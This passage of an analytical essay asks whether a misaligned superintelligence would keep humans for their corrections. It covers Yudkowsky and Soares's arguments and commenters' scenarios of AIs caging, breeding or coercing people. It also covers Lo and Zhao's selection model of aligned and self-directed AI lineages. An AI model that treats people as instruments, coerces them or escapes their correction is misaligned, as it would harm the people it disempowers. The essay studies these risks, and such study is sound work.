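Even if outside correction stays valuable, people may not be the most efficient source of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, make this argument in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They note that in chess a person paired with an AI beats a person alone but loses to the AI alone. They argue that if a superintelligence did benefit from varied perspectives, it could design a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from one another more than people do and use much less energy.

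Today's models provide little of that range, because they share so many errors. A system could increase the variety by training its checkers on different text and with different methods, but nobody knows yet whether that would remove the shared errors. Prompting failed in the forecasting study, which suggests that the changes would have to be made during training. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on something that nobody has built yet, though building it would require no new principle.

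Other substitutes exist already, and what they leave for people depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim to check | Check without a human verdict | What people might still add |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its axioms | Formal proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| A depot is open this morning | Camera or sensor | Observations where there is no sensor |
| A new alloy resists rust | Experiment | Labour, unless robots can do it |
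| A town wants its old station restored | Predictions from past behaviour | The residents' own answer |

In the first three rows, a human verdict substitutes for evidence that a system might obtain directly, so people's advantage should shrink as sensors and robots spread. In the last row, the fact in question is what the residents want. Predictions of their wishes may become very good, but residents can change their minds, and only they can give consent.

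That reason to ask people lasts only if the system's goal depends on what they want, as the robot's does in the off-switch game. The residents' wishes would matter to a system with a different goal only where they affected its plans. For example, it might need to predict whether the residents would block a new railway line, but not to judge whether they had good reasons to.

### Useful is not the same as free

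Even if people remained the best source of some kind of correction, that wouldn't secure good lives for them, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. Their example is an AI that values symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if it valued human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies with few resources. They apply the same reasoning to the hope at Elon Musk's company xAI that an AI which cares about truth and curiosity would keep people around. People produce some truths, but happy and free people are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce them.

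They compare this to hens. People still have no better way to make eggs, and this need led farms to keep hens in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. A reply to the LessWrong essay similarly reversed the essay's farming analogy. The commenter wrote that an AI that needed people for repairs might breed them to be "smart enough to fix AI without being smart enough to fight it". Free people would also be a threat to the AI, and it would need a strong reason to accept that risk. Another commenter wrote that an AI interested in learning might put people in awful situations because those situations were new.

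The essay partly supports these critics. It says an AI would protect people from nuclear war and engineered viruses, and its list of methods includes manipulation, deception and coercion. In a discussion of another essay, *Living with AGI*, a commenter proposes keeping several groups of people alive, with different degrees of autonomy, as "backup layers" for the system.

Unlike a caged hen, which still lays usable eggs, a frightened reviewer is of little use, because someone who fears punishment will approve whatever the system says. A system that needed accurate corrections would therefore have to let its reviewers disagree safely. They would need the freedom to say that a date is wrong, but not the power to shut the system down, choose its goals or live as they like. And a few thousand well-treated experts might supply nearly all the useful corrections, in which case that need would give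 the system no reason to protect everyone else.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives a different reason why AI and people might coexist. It argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents often end up cooperating with or avoiding one another, so an AI with bad goals would be unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people. The argument assumes that people are also powerful enough to help or harm the AI, so it would weaken if they lost bargaining power, even if their corrections stayed useful.

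### A model of evolving dependence

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler guessed that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test that guess with a mathematical model of natural selection. The AIs in the model do not reason or make choices; types that leave more copies become more common. People help by repairing what has failed, such as shared software, rather than by checking facts. The model therefore does not directly address hallucination, but it shows what form dependence on people would have to take to favour behaviour that benefits them.

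Its basic unit is a lineage, meaning many AI instances that share software and infrastructure and so can all fail together. In each generation, a shared failure occurs with probability p. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to make copies, while an aligned one uses a fraction c of them on a service to people. After a failure, people restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Instances also have some capacity to restore themselves, equal to a fraction h of what people provide.

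In ordinary times self-directed instances multiply faster. But growth compounds, so a lineage that is wiped out once never recovers. If people restore only aligned instances and nothing else can restore them, a wholly self-directed lineage ends at the first failure. Some aligned instances then act as insurance. When people offer only restoration and no other reward, the share of aligned instances that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

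p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. The table uses Lo and Zhao's example of a 2% chance of failure and a service that costs 10% of an instance's resources.

| Aligned share favoured by selection | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People target perfectly (s = 100%) | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
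| s = 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| s = 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| s = 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For selection to favour alignment in this example, people must target their help accurately at least 86% of the time, even if the AIs can't restore themselves at all. Once the AIs can restore themselves at about 20% of human capacity, selection favours no alignment, however accurate people are. If people restore every instance alike, aligned ones gain no advantage, even when all of them depend on people.

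Both conditions can weaken. A lineage may do better by investing in its own repairs than by serving people. As the AI population grows, a fixed amount of human help can also be divided among so many AIs that it no longer matters. People must make an effort to tell aligned instances from self-directed ones, but everyone may share the benefit, so those who skip the work can end up better off than those who do it.

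The insurance also depends on instances of a lineage behaving independently. If they all act alike in each generation, the lineage can't mix the two behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same 2% and 10% and perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only while self-restoration is below about 0.6% of human capacity.

Some alignment may still be too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity helps the human population grow, self-directed activity harms it, and both effects increase as the number of AIs per person rises. If AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so the AI population falls too and people don't die out. People lose that protection if AIs can restore themselves well enough to keep growing alone. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times with the same starting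 point and different random failures. In 52% of the runs, alignment passed the level needed for lasting human growth within ten human generations. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of p, c, s or h.
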